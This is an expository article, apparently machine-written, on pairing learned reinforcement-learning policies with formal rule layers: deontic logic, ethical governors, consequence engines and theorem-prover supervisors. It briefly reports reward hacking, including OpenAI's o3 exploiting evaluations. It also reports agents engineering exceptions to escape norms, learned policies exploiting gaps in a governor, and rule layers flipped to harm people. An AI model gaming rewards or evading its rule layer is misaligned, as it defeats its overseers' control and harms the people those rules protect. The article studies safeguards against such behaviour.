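# Combining learned policies with formal rule layers that enforce obligations and prohibitions

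## Learned policies, rule layers and the logic of obligation

Autonomous machines, from warehouse robots to game-playing programs, often choose their actions with a policy, a function that maps the current situation to an action or to probabilities over several actions. A learning algorithm usually produces this function from experience, and the result can be very good at its task with no guarantee that it will respect any particular duty. A rule layer is a formal component that checks or restricts the policy's actions against written norms. A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, usually with a condition attached, as in "stop if the light is red" or "visitors may park here after six".

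Learned policies and formal rule layers are combined because each is strong where the other is weak. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on norm-following machines, describes this trade-off. Logic-based systems are transparent and can derive duties that nobody wrote down explicitly, but they struggle in large, continuous environments where the consequences of an action are unclear. Learned systems cope well with such environments but offer no guarantee about exactly what they have learned.

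### How reward produces a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, with the learner adjusting after each action based on a numerical reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward for that step. The model includes probabilities because actions can fail to have their intended effect. In one of Alcaraz's toy examples, an action leaves the agent in the same state with probability 0.95 and moves it to a new state with probability 0.05.

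Training aims at the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and behaving well from then on. Q-learning, a common method, starts with poor estimates of Q. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Once the estimates settle, the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. In large environments, a neural network replaces the table of estimates, but the principle is the same.

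Nothing in this procedure refers to a duty. The policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, even if that action breaks a rule.

Experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man, a popular test bed in this field, show how often that happens. Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets for 10 points each, and ghosts can kill it. After it eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. Researchers impose an artificial norm, such as a ban on eating ghosts, and count violations. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained policies on the score alone with two standard algorithms. The policies won about 85% of their games, but they also committed between 64% and 94% of the possible violations, depending on the norm. They ate on average about 3.7 of the four ghosts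 they could eat in a game, because eating ghosts raised their score.

The obvious fix is to build the norm into the reward by penalizing violations. This helps, often a great deal, but it has two separate problems.

A reward may fail to describe what its designer intended. Dharna and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot whose reward measures visible clutter may learn to hide things under the table. Their collection of 26 such anecdotes extends to modern foundation models, so scale has not solved the problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "reward hacking" to mean scoring highly by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation without completing the intended task, and it cites outside evaluators who found this in OpenAI's o3 model. A penalty for violations also depends on a measurement, so a policy can learn to avoid the penalty without following the rule.

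The other problem remains even if the measurement is perfect. A reward is a single number, so gains elsewhere can offset the penalty for a violation. Suppose a step north earns 200 points for certain and carries a one-in-ten chance of a violation that loses 1,000. The expected gain is 200 − 100 = 100 points, so a policy that maximises expected return steps north. A larger penalty moves the break-even point, but the policy still weighs violations against gains.

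People usually want norms to limit which policies are acceptable. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the aim as finding the policy that best accomplishes the mission among those that satisfy the norms. The "reward hypothesis", a long-standing working assumption of the field, holds that maximising one cumulative number captures everything we mean by goals, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) began a systematic study of whether it is true. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that it mostly fails for goals of this kind. They showed that when an objective combines several rewards, a single reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum. "Maximise the score, provided compliance reaches this level" is not such a sum, because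 below the level only compliance counts and above it only the score does. "Compliance first, score as a tie-breaker" is not one either. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when every available policy already meets the limit.

One caveat to this result is that any fixed policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward, so a reward that favours a given obedient policy does exist. But this is little help to an engineer who does not yet know what the obedient policy looks like. As Skalse and Abate argue, training in a complex environment also seldom reaches the optimum, so the reward must rank imperfect policies correctly too, which it cannot do here.

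### The vocabulary of norms

If the norms are to stand outside the reward, they need a language of their own. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Its basic operator is O, so that O(p) means "p is obligatory". The other two follow from it, with ¬ standing for "not":

- F(p) = O(¬p): p is forbidden when its absence is obligatory.
- P(p) = ¬O(¬p): p is permissible when its absence is not obligatory.

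In a library, a ban on talking, F(talk), is the same norm as an obligation not to talk, O(¬talk). Readers are permitted to use the window seats, P(window seat), because no rule obliges them to keep away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the standard semantics, in which some possible worlds are acceptable. Something is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable world, permissible if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none. O(p) does not imply p, because a logic of norms has to allow for people violating obligations.

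The permission just defined is called weak permission because it is only the absence of a ban. It makes everything either forbidden or allowed, but real bodies of rules have gaps. The encyclopedia's example is a website storing people's search data before any law had dealt with it. A strong permission is an explicit grant, typically an exception to a ban. One of the norm sets that Neufeld and colleagues use forbids eating ghosts but expressly allows eating the blue one. The difference matters for a rule layer because, under weak permission, any case the rule-writers forgot counts as allowed.

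Most norms are conditional, written O(p | q) for "p is obligatory when q holds". Many are also defeasible, meaning they hold unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides them. Some rule layers run a theorem prover built for defeasible rules.

Norms tend to use terms for things that sensors cannot detect directly. Constitutive rules connect these terms to what an agent can detect by specifying that one thing counts as another, sometimes only in a certain context. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item in a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, provided the person is not the shop's manager. Such rules can form chains. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives Pac-Man a duty of benevolence. Eating a person is not benevolent, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and moving into the cell of a scared ghost counts as eating it. Together,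 these rules turn an abstract duty into a ban on a specific move.

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force only when someone has violated another obligation. *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* offers an everyday case: "If you have hurt her feelings, you should make amends." Such norms are everywhere in law and morals, and they break the simplest deontic logic. The best-known demonstration is the "gentle murder" case, which James Forrester published in 1984. Take three statements:

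1. Doe must not kill: O(¬kill).
2. If Doe kills, Doe must kill gently: kill → O(kill gently).
3. Doe kills.

Statements 2 and 3 give O(kill gently). Killing gently entails killing, and in standard deontic logic anything an obligatory act entails is also obligatory. O(kill) therefore follows, which contradicts statement 1. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a rule layer using this logic could derive, after one violation, that every action is both required and prohibited.

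Logicians mostly respond by treating O(q | p) as a notion in its own right, where q is obligatory given p if q holds in the best of the worlds where p is true. This definition leaves open when a plain duty follows from a conditional one. If the fact that Doe will kill were enough, Doe would have a duty to kill gently even if the murder were avoidable. A cautious answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls restricted factual detachment, allows the inference only once p is settled and nobody can change it. This suits a machine that decides moment by moment, because the original ban applies while a violation can still be avoided, and the duty to make amends applies once it has happened.

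### Norms over time

Many duties concern sequences of events. Temporal logic adds operators for these, mainly the following three. "Always p" (□p) means that p holds at every moment, as in "the guard on the saw is always down". "Eventually p" (◇p) means that p holds at some moment, as in "the borrower eventually returns the book". "p until q" (p U q) means that p holds up to the moment when q does, as in "the patient fasts until the operation is over". "Always p" is equivalent to "not eventually not p".

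These operators can describe what happens but not what ought to happen. Neufeld and colleagues therefore follow an older idea and write down the condition under which an agent violates the norm. The obligation O(α | β) becomes ◇(β ∧ ¬α), "at some moment β holds and α does not". If β triggers a duty to achieve α before a deadline δ, the violation is ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)), meaning that after the trigger, α stays false until the deadline arrives. In their game, one such norm obliges Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, which directly conflicts with the ban on eating ghosts.

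### One decision from sensor to action

A single move in Pac-Man shows how the parts fit together. When Pac-Man is at a crossing, the sensors provide an image of the maze as a grid of grey pixels, with no labels identifying the ghosts.

Next, a labelling function turns the raw state into the facts that the rules mention, such as "Pac-Man is at this cell", "the blue ghost is one cell to the north" and "the blue ghost is scared". An MDP with a labelling function is called a labelled MDP.

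The rule layer takes these facts and the list of possible actions, which are north, south, east, west and stop. A constitutive rule says that moving into a scared ghost's cell counts as eating it. Whether a step north does that depends on where the ghost goes next, so the layer also needs a transition model, which predicts the result of each action. A cautious layer treats a possible collision as a collision, so north counts as eating a ghost. Because the prohibition F(eat ghost) is in force, the layer removes north from the list.

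The policy then ranks the remaining actions. Suppose its Q-values are 640 for north, 455 for west and less for the others. It would have gone north on its own, but north has been ruled out, so it goes west. The game carries out the move, the ghosts move, and the loop repeats with a new image.

In this version the layer acts before the policy chooses. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that correct a system while it runs, contrasts this with a layer that checks the policy's choice and replaces it if it breaks a rule. The second kind of layer needs less access to the policy, because it needs to see only the action chosen at each step. But it has to supply the replacement, and it may have no information about which permitted action serves the task best. Either kind of layer can check the next step alone or look further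 ahead. A shield looks further ahead, using a model of the environment to block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable or too likely.

Rules can also apply during training, as penalties in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses a rule layer this way, evaluating each action with a formal logic and feeding the result back into learning. The resulting policy runs without a supervisor, so nothing blocks it from taking a forbidden action. According to Könighofer and colleagues, such penalties reduce the risk of violations after training, but preventing violations during training requires an extra restriction on which actions the learner may try.

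The remaining option is to enforce the rules inside the neural network. A final layer can reshape the network's output so that forbidden actions have zero probability, or so that a numerical command such as a steering angle always falls within the allowed range. Because the constraint is then part of the function that training adjusts, the policy can learn to work within it.

### The form of a guarantee

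When engineers guarantee that such a system will obey a norm, the guarantee nearly always depends on the same four assumptions: the rules say what their writers meant, the labelling is right, the transition model is right, and the layer controls the action. Where chance plays a part, the guarantee is only that the norm holds with at least a given probability. The logic proves that this conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. If one of them is false, the system may still behave well, but there is no proof that it will.

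**Faithful rules.** The written norms, constitutive rules and exceptions must match their purpose. A ban on eating ghosts can be a well-formed formula even if its exception is badly drawn. Alcaraz worries in particular about norm avoidance, where an agent brings about the conditions of an exception so that the norm no longer applies. Alcaraz answers the suggestion that people should simply write norms more carefully by pointing out that programmers have missed conceptual flaws many times, including integer overflow.

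The rule layer depends on correct labelling. If the image-reader misses the scared ghost, the rule layer applies its rules correctly to false information and lets Pac-Man go north. Neufeld and colleagues assume a correct labelling function, and acknowledge that this would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems. They suggest that object detection could supply the labels, which would make the labelling a learned component too.

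The layer needs a correct transition model, one that predicts at least those effects of an action that matter to the norm. For shields, Könighofer and colleagues require a model that captures all the safety-relevant dynamics of the environment. Enforcing a ban on an act itself, such as sending a certain command, takes hardly any prediction, while enforcing a ban on collisions takes a great deal.

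**Control of the action.** The guarantee lasts, in the survey's phrase, "as long as the shield is used". Every action has to pass through the layer, and the machine then has to do what the layer approved. However good its rules are, a robot fails this condition if its motors also accept commands from a second program or if its wheels slip.

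## Ethical governors that veto a proposed action

Between 2008 and 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, with funding from the US Army Research Office. The governor sits between the robot's controller and its actuators and checks every lethal action the controller proposes. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within set bounds. According to Dennis and Fisher's survey, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the field generally credits Arkin's team with the first machine that reasons explicitly about ethics.

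### How Arkin's governor decides

The governor receives the controller's proposed action, data from the robot's perception, the stored norms, and outside intelligence. The perception system gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a measure of certainty. Each mission has a certainty threshold, fixed beforehand. The robot may not attack a target whose certainty is below the threshold, but it may try tactics to raise the certainty.

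A process called evidential reasoning turns this input into logical assertions, such as "the target is discriminated" (identified with enough certainty) or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The governor repeats this labelling step each time the controller proposes an action.

Constraint application then compares the assertions with the norms. Each norm is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), a legal origin, a human-readable description, an on/off switch, and a logical formula for when it applies. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when the target is discriminated and is near a cultural landmark. A long-term store holds norms from the laws of war, and a short-term store holds the rules of engagement for the current mission.

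The whole procedure runs only while someone has authorised lethal force and taken responsibility for it. Let f₁, …, fₘ be the conditions of the active prohibitions and o₁, …, oₙ those of the active obligations. The governor permits force only if

¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₘ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ)

The robot may attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one rule of engagement obliges it to. Weak permission, the mere absence of a prohibition, is not enough.

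Because of this asymmetry, forgetting an obligation is a fairly safe mistake, since the robot then attacks less often than the rule-writers intended. Forgetting a prohibition makes it attack more often than intended, and missing a fact can do the same. If the robot fails to detect a cemetery, the condition for the cultural-property ban evaluates as false, and the ban does not stop the attack.

When an attack passes this test, the governor still has to make it proportionate. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches the positions from which the robot could release it, discarding any that would break a prohibition. It estimates the casualties and structural damage for the remaining positions and chooses the one that would do the least harm. A table of hypothetical values sets how much collateral damage is acceptable for a target's military importance, which is rated from one to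 five. For example, only low damage is acceptable at level two, but high damage is acceptable at level five. If the best position would do too much harm, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

Operators can override the governor by switching individual norms on or off, so any guarantee covers only the norms that are switched on. Changing the laws of war requires a special "two-key" permission. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which norm was responsible to the operator and the robot's planner so that they can look for another plan.

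### What the prototype demonstrated

Arkin's team demonstrated the prototype only in simulation, with an unmanned aircraft on a mission to find and attack enemy units inside designated zones. They designed the controller to propose attacking every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the governor suppressed the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a heavily populated apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out the target, and an obligation to engage convoys was in force. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings but still put the taxi's occupants at risk. The table allowed that much harm for a target of this importance.

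Both simulated scenarios show the logic running as designed but leave open how often the governor would be right in the field. As Dennis and Fisher point out, the case studies assume that the robot can identify targets accurately, and they give it the relevant information up front.

### The discrimination objection

Critics of autonomous weapons, including the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, object that a governor can be no more reliable than its ability to tell civilians from combatants. If the perception system mislabels a farmer as a combatant, the governor will not apply the rules that protect civilians to the farmer, however well those rules are written.

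Nallur (2020) goes further in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, arguing that discrimination and proportionality are fundamentally difficult to assess and therefore difficult to turn into constraints. In Nallur's view, no known governor could work out whether a response is proportionate. If that is right, better cameras would not be enough. Arkin's prototype does calculate proportionality, but it uses a table of hypothetical values, and someone would still have to justify the real ones.

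In reply, Arkin treated identification as a separate problem. The team called accurate discrimination "a major assumption" of the research, said it believed machines would eventually achieve it, and presented the governor as a way to act ethically on that information once it exists. The design also partly accounts for doubt by prohibiting attacks on uncertain targets.

This division of labour is reasonable, but the critics' main point still holds. The threshold helps only if the certainty figures are accurate. A target that the perception system labels a combatant with 99% certainty passes the check whether or not the label is right. The governor's practical value therefore depends on the perception system's error rates, which the demonstration did not provide.

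Arkin's later work moves towards testing the whole system. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes running many simulated variants of a mission, such as the old convoy scenario, and scoring how well a weapon system complies with the law. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means minimal compliance, and higher numbers mean better compliance. Optional letters record ethical conduct beyond what the law requires. The tests would measure target sensing, among other things, but the paper reports no scores for any system.

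### A governor for patients and caregivers

Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, adapted the design for healthcare. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, which makes their feelings hard to read and can damage their relationship with a caregiver. Shim and Arkin's robot would sit in on therapy sessions and intervene when someone's dignity was at risk. Its governor monitors the patient and caregiver, so it has no robot policy to veto.

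The military governor only had to permit or refuse an attack, but a mediator needs a range of responses. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each of which triggers its own response. They drew up six rules from clinical literature. Four are prohibitions on yelling, foul language, interrupting and withdrawn silence. The other two are obligations that the patient stay until the end of the session and that the session remain safe.

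Each rule needs a measurable proxy for a human situation. For yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes and reacts if the voice later stays far enough above that average for long enough. A pressure sensor in the seat detects when the patient leaves, and a time limit keeps a change of posture from counting. These proxies work as constitutive rules, and they can be wrong. For example, prolonged silence counts as withdrawal, but the patient may be listening. Shim and Arkin suggest using posture and gaze as further evidence.

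To evaluate the governor, the team showed people aged 60 or over videos of its interventions and asked whether the robot's responses were appropriate (project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*). Such interviews can show whether people find the interventions acceptable, but not how often the sensors misread a situation.

### Simulating every option

Arkin's governor can always fall back on not firing, but a robot that looks after people has no such default, because doing nothing may allow someone to come to harm. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, therefore built a layer that compares the results of all available actions. Its core is a simulator, called a "consequence engine", that predicts how each action would affect the robot and anyone nearby.

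In their main example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The layer rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person, which keeps them out of the hole. A ban on collisions would have blocked this action, which was the only one that helped.

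The team tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole. A second e-puck stood in for the human. It could not detect the hole, but it turned away from obstacles, so the first robot could save it by getting in its way. Every half second, the engine could simulate about 30 possible moves, each up to 10 seconds ahead.

On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time, and with one "human" present it made the rescue in every run. The team then sent two humans towards the hole at once. They deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Winfield reported in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that the robot saved one human in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

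The robot had enough time to save at least one human, but it dithered, starting towards one, turning almost immediately towards the other, and reaching neither in time. The engine reassessed the situation from scratch twice a second, and the two rescues were almost equally urgent, so its choice could easily flip. Chance also contributed to the successes, since small differences in starting time and position sometimes made one human the clear priority.

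The robot lost both humans in 42% of the runs because nothing in its decision procedure made it stick to a choice. It had the information it needed, since an overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position and the researchers had programmed the hole into its model of the world.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later version with a possible remedy. This version, tested on humanoid NAO robots, reduced the options to at most five, and its layer intervened only when the best option beat the next best by a set margin. In four experiments, the robot protected itself when nothing else was at stake, obeyed an order that put it in danger, and disobeyed an order when a human needed rescuing. But each experiment had only one "human", so none of them tested whether the margin stops the dithering. If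 two rescues were equally good, neither would beat the other by the margin, and the robot might carry on with its original task.

### What model checking proved

Model checking tests a logical property against every possible run of a program, while trials cover only a sample of what can happen. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies model checking to the consequence engine.

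Their tool required a Java program and a finite world, so they checked a rewritten version of the engine rather than the code that had controlled the e-pucks. They replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at each turn.

The e-puck version added up weighted scores for danger and for progress towards the goal. The rewritten engine instead keeps only the actions with the least severe outcomes for humans, and among those it keeps the ones with the least severe outcomes for the robot. Human safety therefore always comes first, without depending on the choice of weights.

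Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They also proved that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen into the hole. They could not prove the stronger claim that the humans never fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human it needed to reach. A probabilistic analysis of the same model found that one human never fell, while the other fell with a probability of about 72%. This probability was high mainly because the robot's first move in the simplified set-up always took it to a far corner.

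They also checked the engine without any particular environment. They gave it four abstract actions and had the model checker try every combination of four outcomes for each one: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. In all 65,536 (2¹⁶) combinations, the engine selected an action predicted to leave a human in the hole only if every other action was too.

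The proof takes the engine's predictions as given, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that any such system is limited by its simulator. They also point out that the engine simulates only one action, so it cannot detect when a harmless action leads to a situation where every later option is bad. Shields address this by checking further ahead.

### How a small change can reverse the layer

A rule layer also has to stay as its designers wrote it. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that someone could easily turn one against its purpose. The study gave a robot an ethical layer that helped a "human", again played by a robot, pick the winning button in a simple game. A very small change to the layer made the robot compete with the human for the reward. Another made it point the human towards the losing button.

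The reversal is easy because helping and harming require much the same abilities. To help someone, the layer has to predict what they will do and know which outcomes are good for them, and a robot can use both abilities against them. Nallur adds that even a typing error could reverse the robot's priorities.

Engineers can make a robot's ethical rules harder to tamper with, as Arkin's two-key permission does for rules based on the laws of war. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a robot that must verify its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing misuse requires regulation and legislation.

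### From scripted controllers to learned policies

Hardly any of this work applied a governor to a learned policy. Arkin's simulated aircraft proposed attacking whatever enemy it identified, the e-pucks combined a few pre-programmed movements, and the robot in the grid took whichever permitted move brought it closest to its goal. Because the governors are separate from the controller, a learned policy could in principle replace it, but the experiments did not test this. The change could matter because a policy trained with a governor, unlike a fixed controller, may learn to exploit whatever the governor fails to catch.

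Some recent designs do allow for learning. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, name the governor and the consequence engine as the closest ancestors of their own filter, which can sit on top of any policy, including a learned one. When the policy proposes action u₀ in state x, the filter chooses the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(x, u)

The first term measures how far the new action departs from the proposal. Ψ is the total severity of any norm violations, weighted by η. The filter changes the action as little as possible, but it no longer has a strict veto, because if η is too small it will allow a minor violation to avoid a large correction. In an illustrative multi-agent simulation, the full version of the filter reduced near-collisions from about 19% of time steps to 2.4%.

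Batzorig and colleagues name two other successors from 2026, a governor for robotic manipulation and an architecture called GRACE. They say both combine symbolic reasoning about obligations with learned components that assess risk.

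## Normative supervisors that run a theorem prover in the control loop

Arkin's governor combines its norms in one fixed formula, in which any prohibition that applies blocks the attack. Real bodies of rules are usually more complicated, with exceptions, exceptions to those exceptions, and duties that arise only after a violation. Researchers at TU Wien in Vienna and the Australian research agency CSIRO built a rule layer for such norms and attached it to a learned policy. Their "normative supervisor" runs a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules by formal proof, each time the policy is about to act. The norms are kept in a list outside the policy, so people can change them without retraining it. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports extensive tests of the supervisor.

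### Defeasible deontic logic

The team wrote its norms in defeasible deontic logic, which one of its members, Guido Governatori, had helped to develop. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, which says which of two conflicting rules wins. Besides constitutive rules, it has regulative rules, which oblige, forbid or permit. Each rule also has one of three strengths:

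- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. Whenever its condition holds, so does its conclusion.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) normally gives its conclusion, but a conflicting rule can stop it.
- A defeater (⇝) proves nothing itself and can only stop a conflicting defeasible rule. It is the natural way to write a permission that makes an exception to a ban.

The prover constructs a proof in three phases. It first finds an argument, which is a strict or defeasible rule that supports the conclusion and whose condition holds. It then collects the counter-arguments, which are all the rules that support the opposite conclusion. Finally, it must rebut each one by showing either that the counter-argument's condition does not hold or that a superior rule supporting the original conclusion applies.

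Take a hospital with these rules about phones:

- r₁: on the ward ⇒ O(¬phone)
- r₂: on call ⇝ O(phone)
- r₃: near a scanner ⇒ O(¬phone)
- r₄: in the scanner room → near a scanner
- r₃ > r₂

The prover checks whether a doctor who is on the ward and on call is forbidden to use a phone. Rule r₁ supports the prohibition, but rule r₂ counters it because the doctor is on call. To rebut r₂, the prover needs an applicable rule that is superior to it. The only candidate is r₃, which does not apply because the doctor is not near a scanner. The proof of the prohibition therefore fails, and the doctor may use the phone. The doctor has no duty to use it, because r₂ is a defeater and cannot prove its own conclusion.

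When the doctor walks into the scanner room, rule r₄ adds the fact that the doctor is near a scanner, so r₃ applies. The ban is now proved, because r₃ overrides r₂, the only argument against it. If r₁ had been strict, the ban would have held from the start, whether or not the doctor was on call.

Defeasible reasoning avoids the contradiction that the gentle-murder case produces in standard deontic logic. If two defeasible rules of equal rank require opposite things, the prover derives neither duty.

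Reasoning in this logic is also fast, because the time needed to derive all the conclusions of a theory grows only in proportion to the theory's size. The team used SPINdle, an open-source Java prover that Lam and Governatori introduced in *The making of SPINdle*. It can handle theories of more than a million rules. More recently, *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encoded a set of robot laws in the same logic.

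### From game state to permitted moves

In "vegan" Pac-Man, eating any ghost is forbidden. The maze is 20 by 11 cells, with 97 food pellets, two power pellets, and a blue and an orange ghost that wander at random. The supervisor sits between the code that identifies the current state and the policy that picks a move.

Suppose Pac-Man is at cell (2, 3) and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, at (2, 5). The supervisor then takes these steps:

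1. It translates the state into facts: Pac-Man is at (2, 3), the ghost is at (2, 5), and the ghost is scared.
2. It generates the constitutive rules that matter for these positions. A step north would take Pac-Man to (2, 4), and the ghost could enter that cell at the same moment. The rule is therefore "Pac-Man at (2, 3), ghost at (2, 5) → ghost in north range".
3. It adds the norm itself, ⇒ O(¬eat), which has no condition and so always applies. It also adds a rule connecting the norm to a move: "ghost scared, ghost in north range, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north)".
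4. It calls SPINdle. No rule supports eating the ghost, so the ban on eating stands. All the conditions of the connecting rule hold, so SPINdle also derives a ban on moving north.
5. It removes north from the list of available moves and passes the rest to the policy.

The connecting rule in step 3 reverses the constitutive rule "moving north counts as eating the ghost" because the prover has to derive a ban on the concrete move from a ban on the abstract act.

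Writing a range rule for every pair of cells in advance would slow the prover, so the supervisor generates only the rules it needs and discards them afterwards. The resulting theories rarely had more than 50 rules. SPINdle processed each theory in 1.1 milliseconds on average and at most 97 milliseconds.

Neufeld and colleagues proved that this procedure returns either an empty list or a list of moves that comply with the theory the supervisor has just built. The facts in that theory are perfect because the game program supplies every ghost's exact position, though the team acknowledges that more complex applications may not have such accurate information. The collision prediction is hand-written and treats every possible collision as an actual one.

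### Choosing the lesser evil

If every available move is forbidden, the list comes back empty, but Pac-Man still has to do something. The supervisor then scores each move:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

To score a move, the supervisor adds the obligation to make that move to the theory as a fact and runs SPINdle again. A fact beats any defeasible rule that conflicts with it, so SPINdle's log lists the norms against the move as defeated and the norms that the move respects as applied. The supervisor ignores rules whose conditions do not hold. It passes the move with the highest score, or all of the top moves if there is a tie, to the policy, which chooses. This took 45.6 milliseconds on average. The team took the principle of preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed what to do when commands in the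 Vedas conflict.

The same score lets the supervisor handle contrary-to-duty obligations. The team added a rule modelled on the gentle murder paradox, eat ⇒ O(stop), under which Pac-Man must stand still if it eats a ghost. They tested the rule on a violation from the game logs, in which one scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and the other was just around a corner to the northwest. Pac-Man could go east, go west or stop, and any of these might end with a ghost being eaten.

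Under the vegan norm alone, the three moves tie. With the extra rule, going east or west breaks two norms, while stopping breaks one and obeys the other. On those two norms alone, stopping scores 1 − 1 = 0 and each other move scores 0 − 2 = −2, so the supervisor forwards only "stop". The original ban stays in force, and the supervisor still records a violation.

A weakness of this score is that it counts rules regardless of the harm behind them. Neufeld's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses this to protect the blue ghost more than the orange one, by adding a second ban on eating the blue ghost. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man then ate about 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones. But anyone who writes one norm as two rules also doubles its weight, perhaps without noticing.

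The thesis identifies two deeper problems. First, there is no general proof that the highest-scoring move violates the fewest norms, because the score depends on how the constitutive rules are written. The second problem concerns duties that an agent can fulfil in several ways. Suppose an agent must negotiate, and two different actions each count as negotiating. The agent should be free to choose either, but the supervisor reasons only about bans and duties attached to particular actions, so it would have to make both obligatory. An agent that can do only one thing at a time would then face a contradiction.

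Neufeld therefore built another version of the reasoner. For each available action, it assumes that the agent performs the action and then looks for anything that is obligatory but not true. When no action is compliant, this version provably selects one with the fewest violations. It must call the prover for every available action at every step, while the original version usually needs only one call per step.

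Neufeld tried this version on a game in which a merchant carries goods through dangerous country. The merchant had to stay out of danger and, if attacked, had to negotiate by giving up its goods. One dangerous area was unavoidable, so the merchant went through it and handed over its goods. Later it took a safe detour around another dangerous area. Under a cruder reading of the rules, the merchant would have failed one of these tests, either by refusing to leave home or by treating the handover as permission to enter danger.

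### Results over 1,000 games

The 2022 experiments used two policies. The "hungry" policy could tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and had learned to eat the scared ones for points. The "safe" policy could not tell them apart and had learned to avoid all ghosts. Both trained for 250 games, and each combination of policy and norms ran for 1,000 test games. The "vegetarian" norms forbid eating the blue ghost but no other.

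| Policy | Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | None | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Hungry | Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | about 43 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 blue, about 790 orange |
| Safe | None | 90.5% | 1,208 | about 67 |
| Safe | Vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | about 20 |

The supervisor cut the hungry policy's ghost-eating by more than 97% and left its share of wins almost unchanged. Its average score fell by about 400 points, as expected when up to 800 points per game are off limits. Neufeld and colleagues compare these results with those of a policy that another research team trained to follow the vegan norm without a supervisor. That policy ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games, about the same rate as the supervised policy, and scored slightly more.

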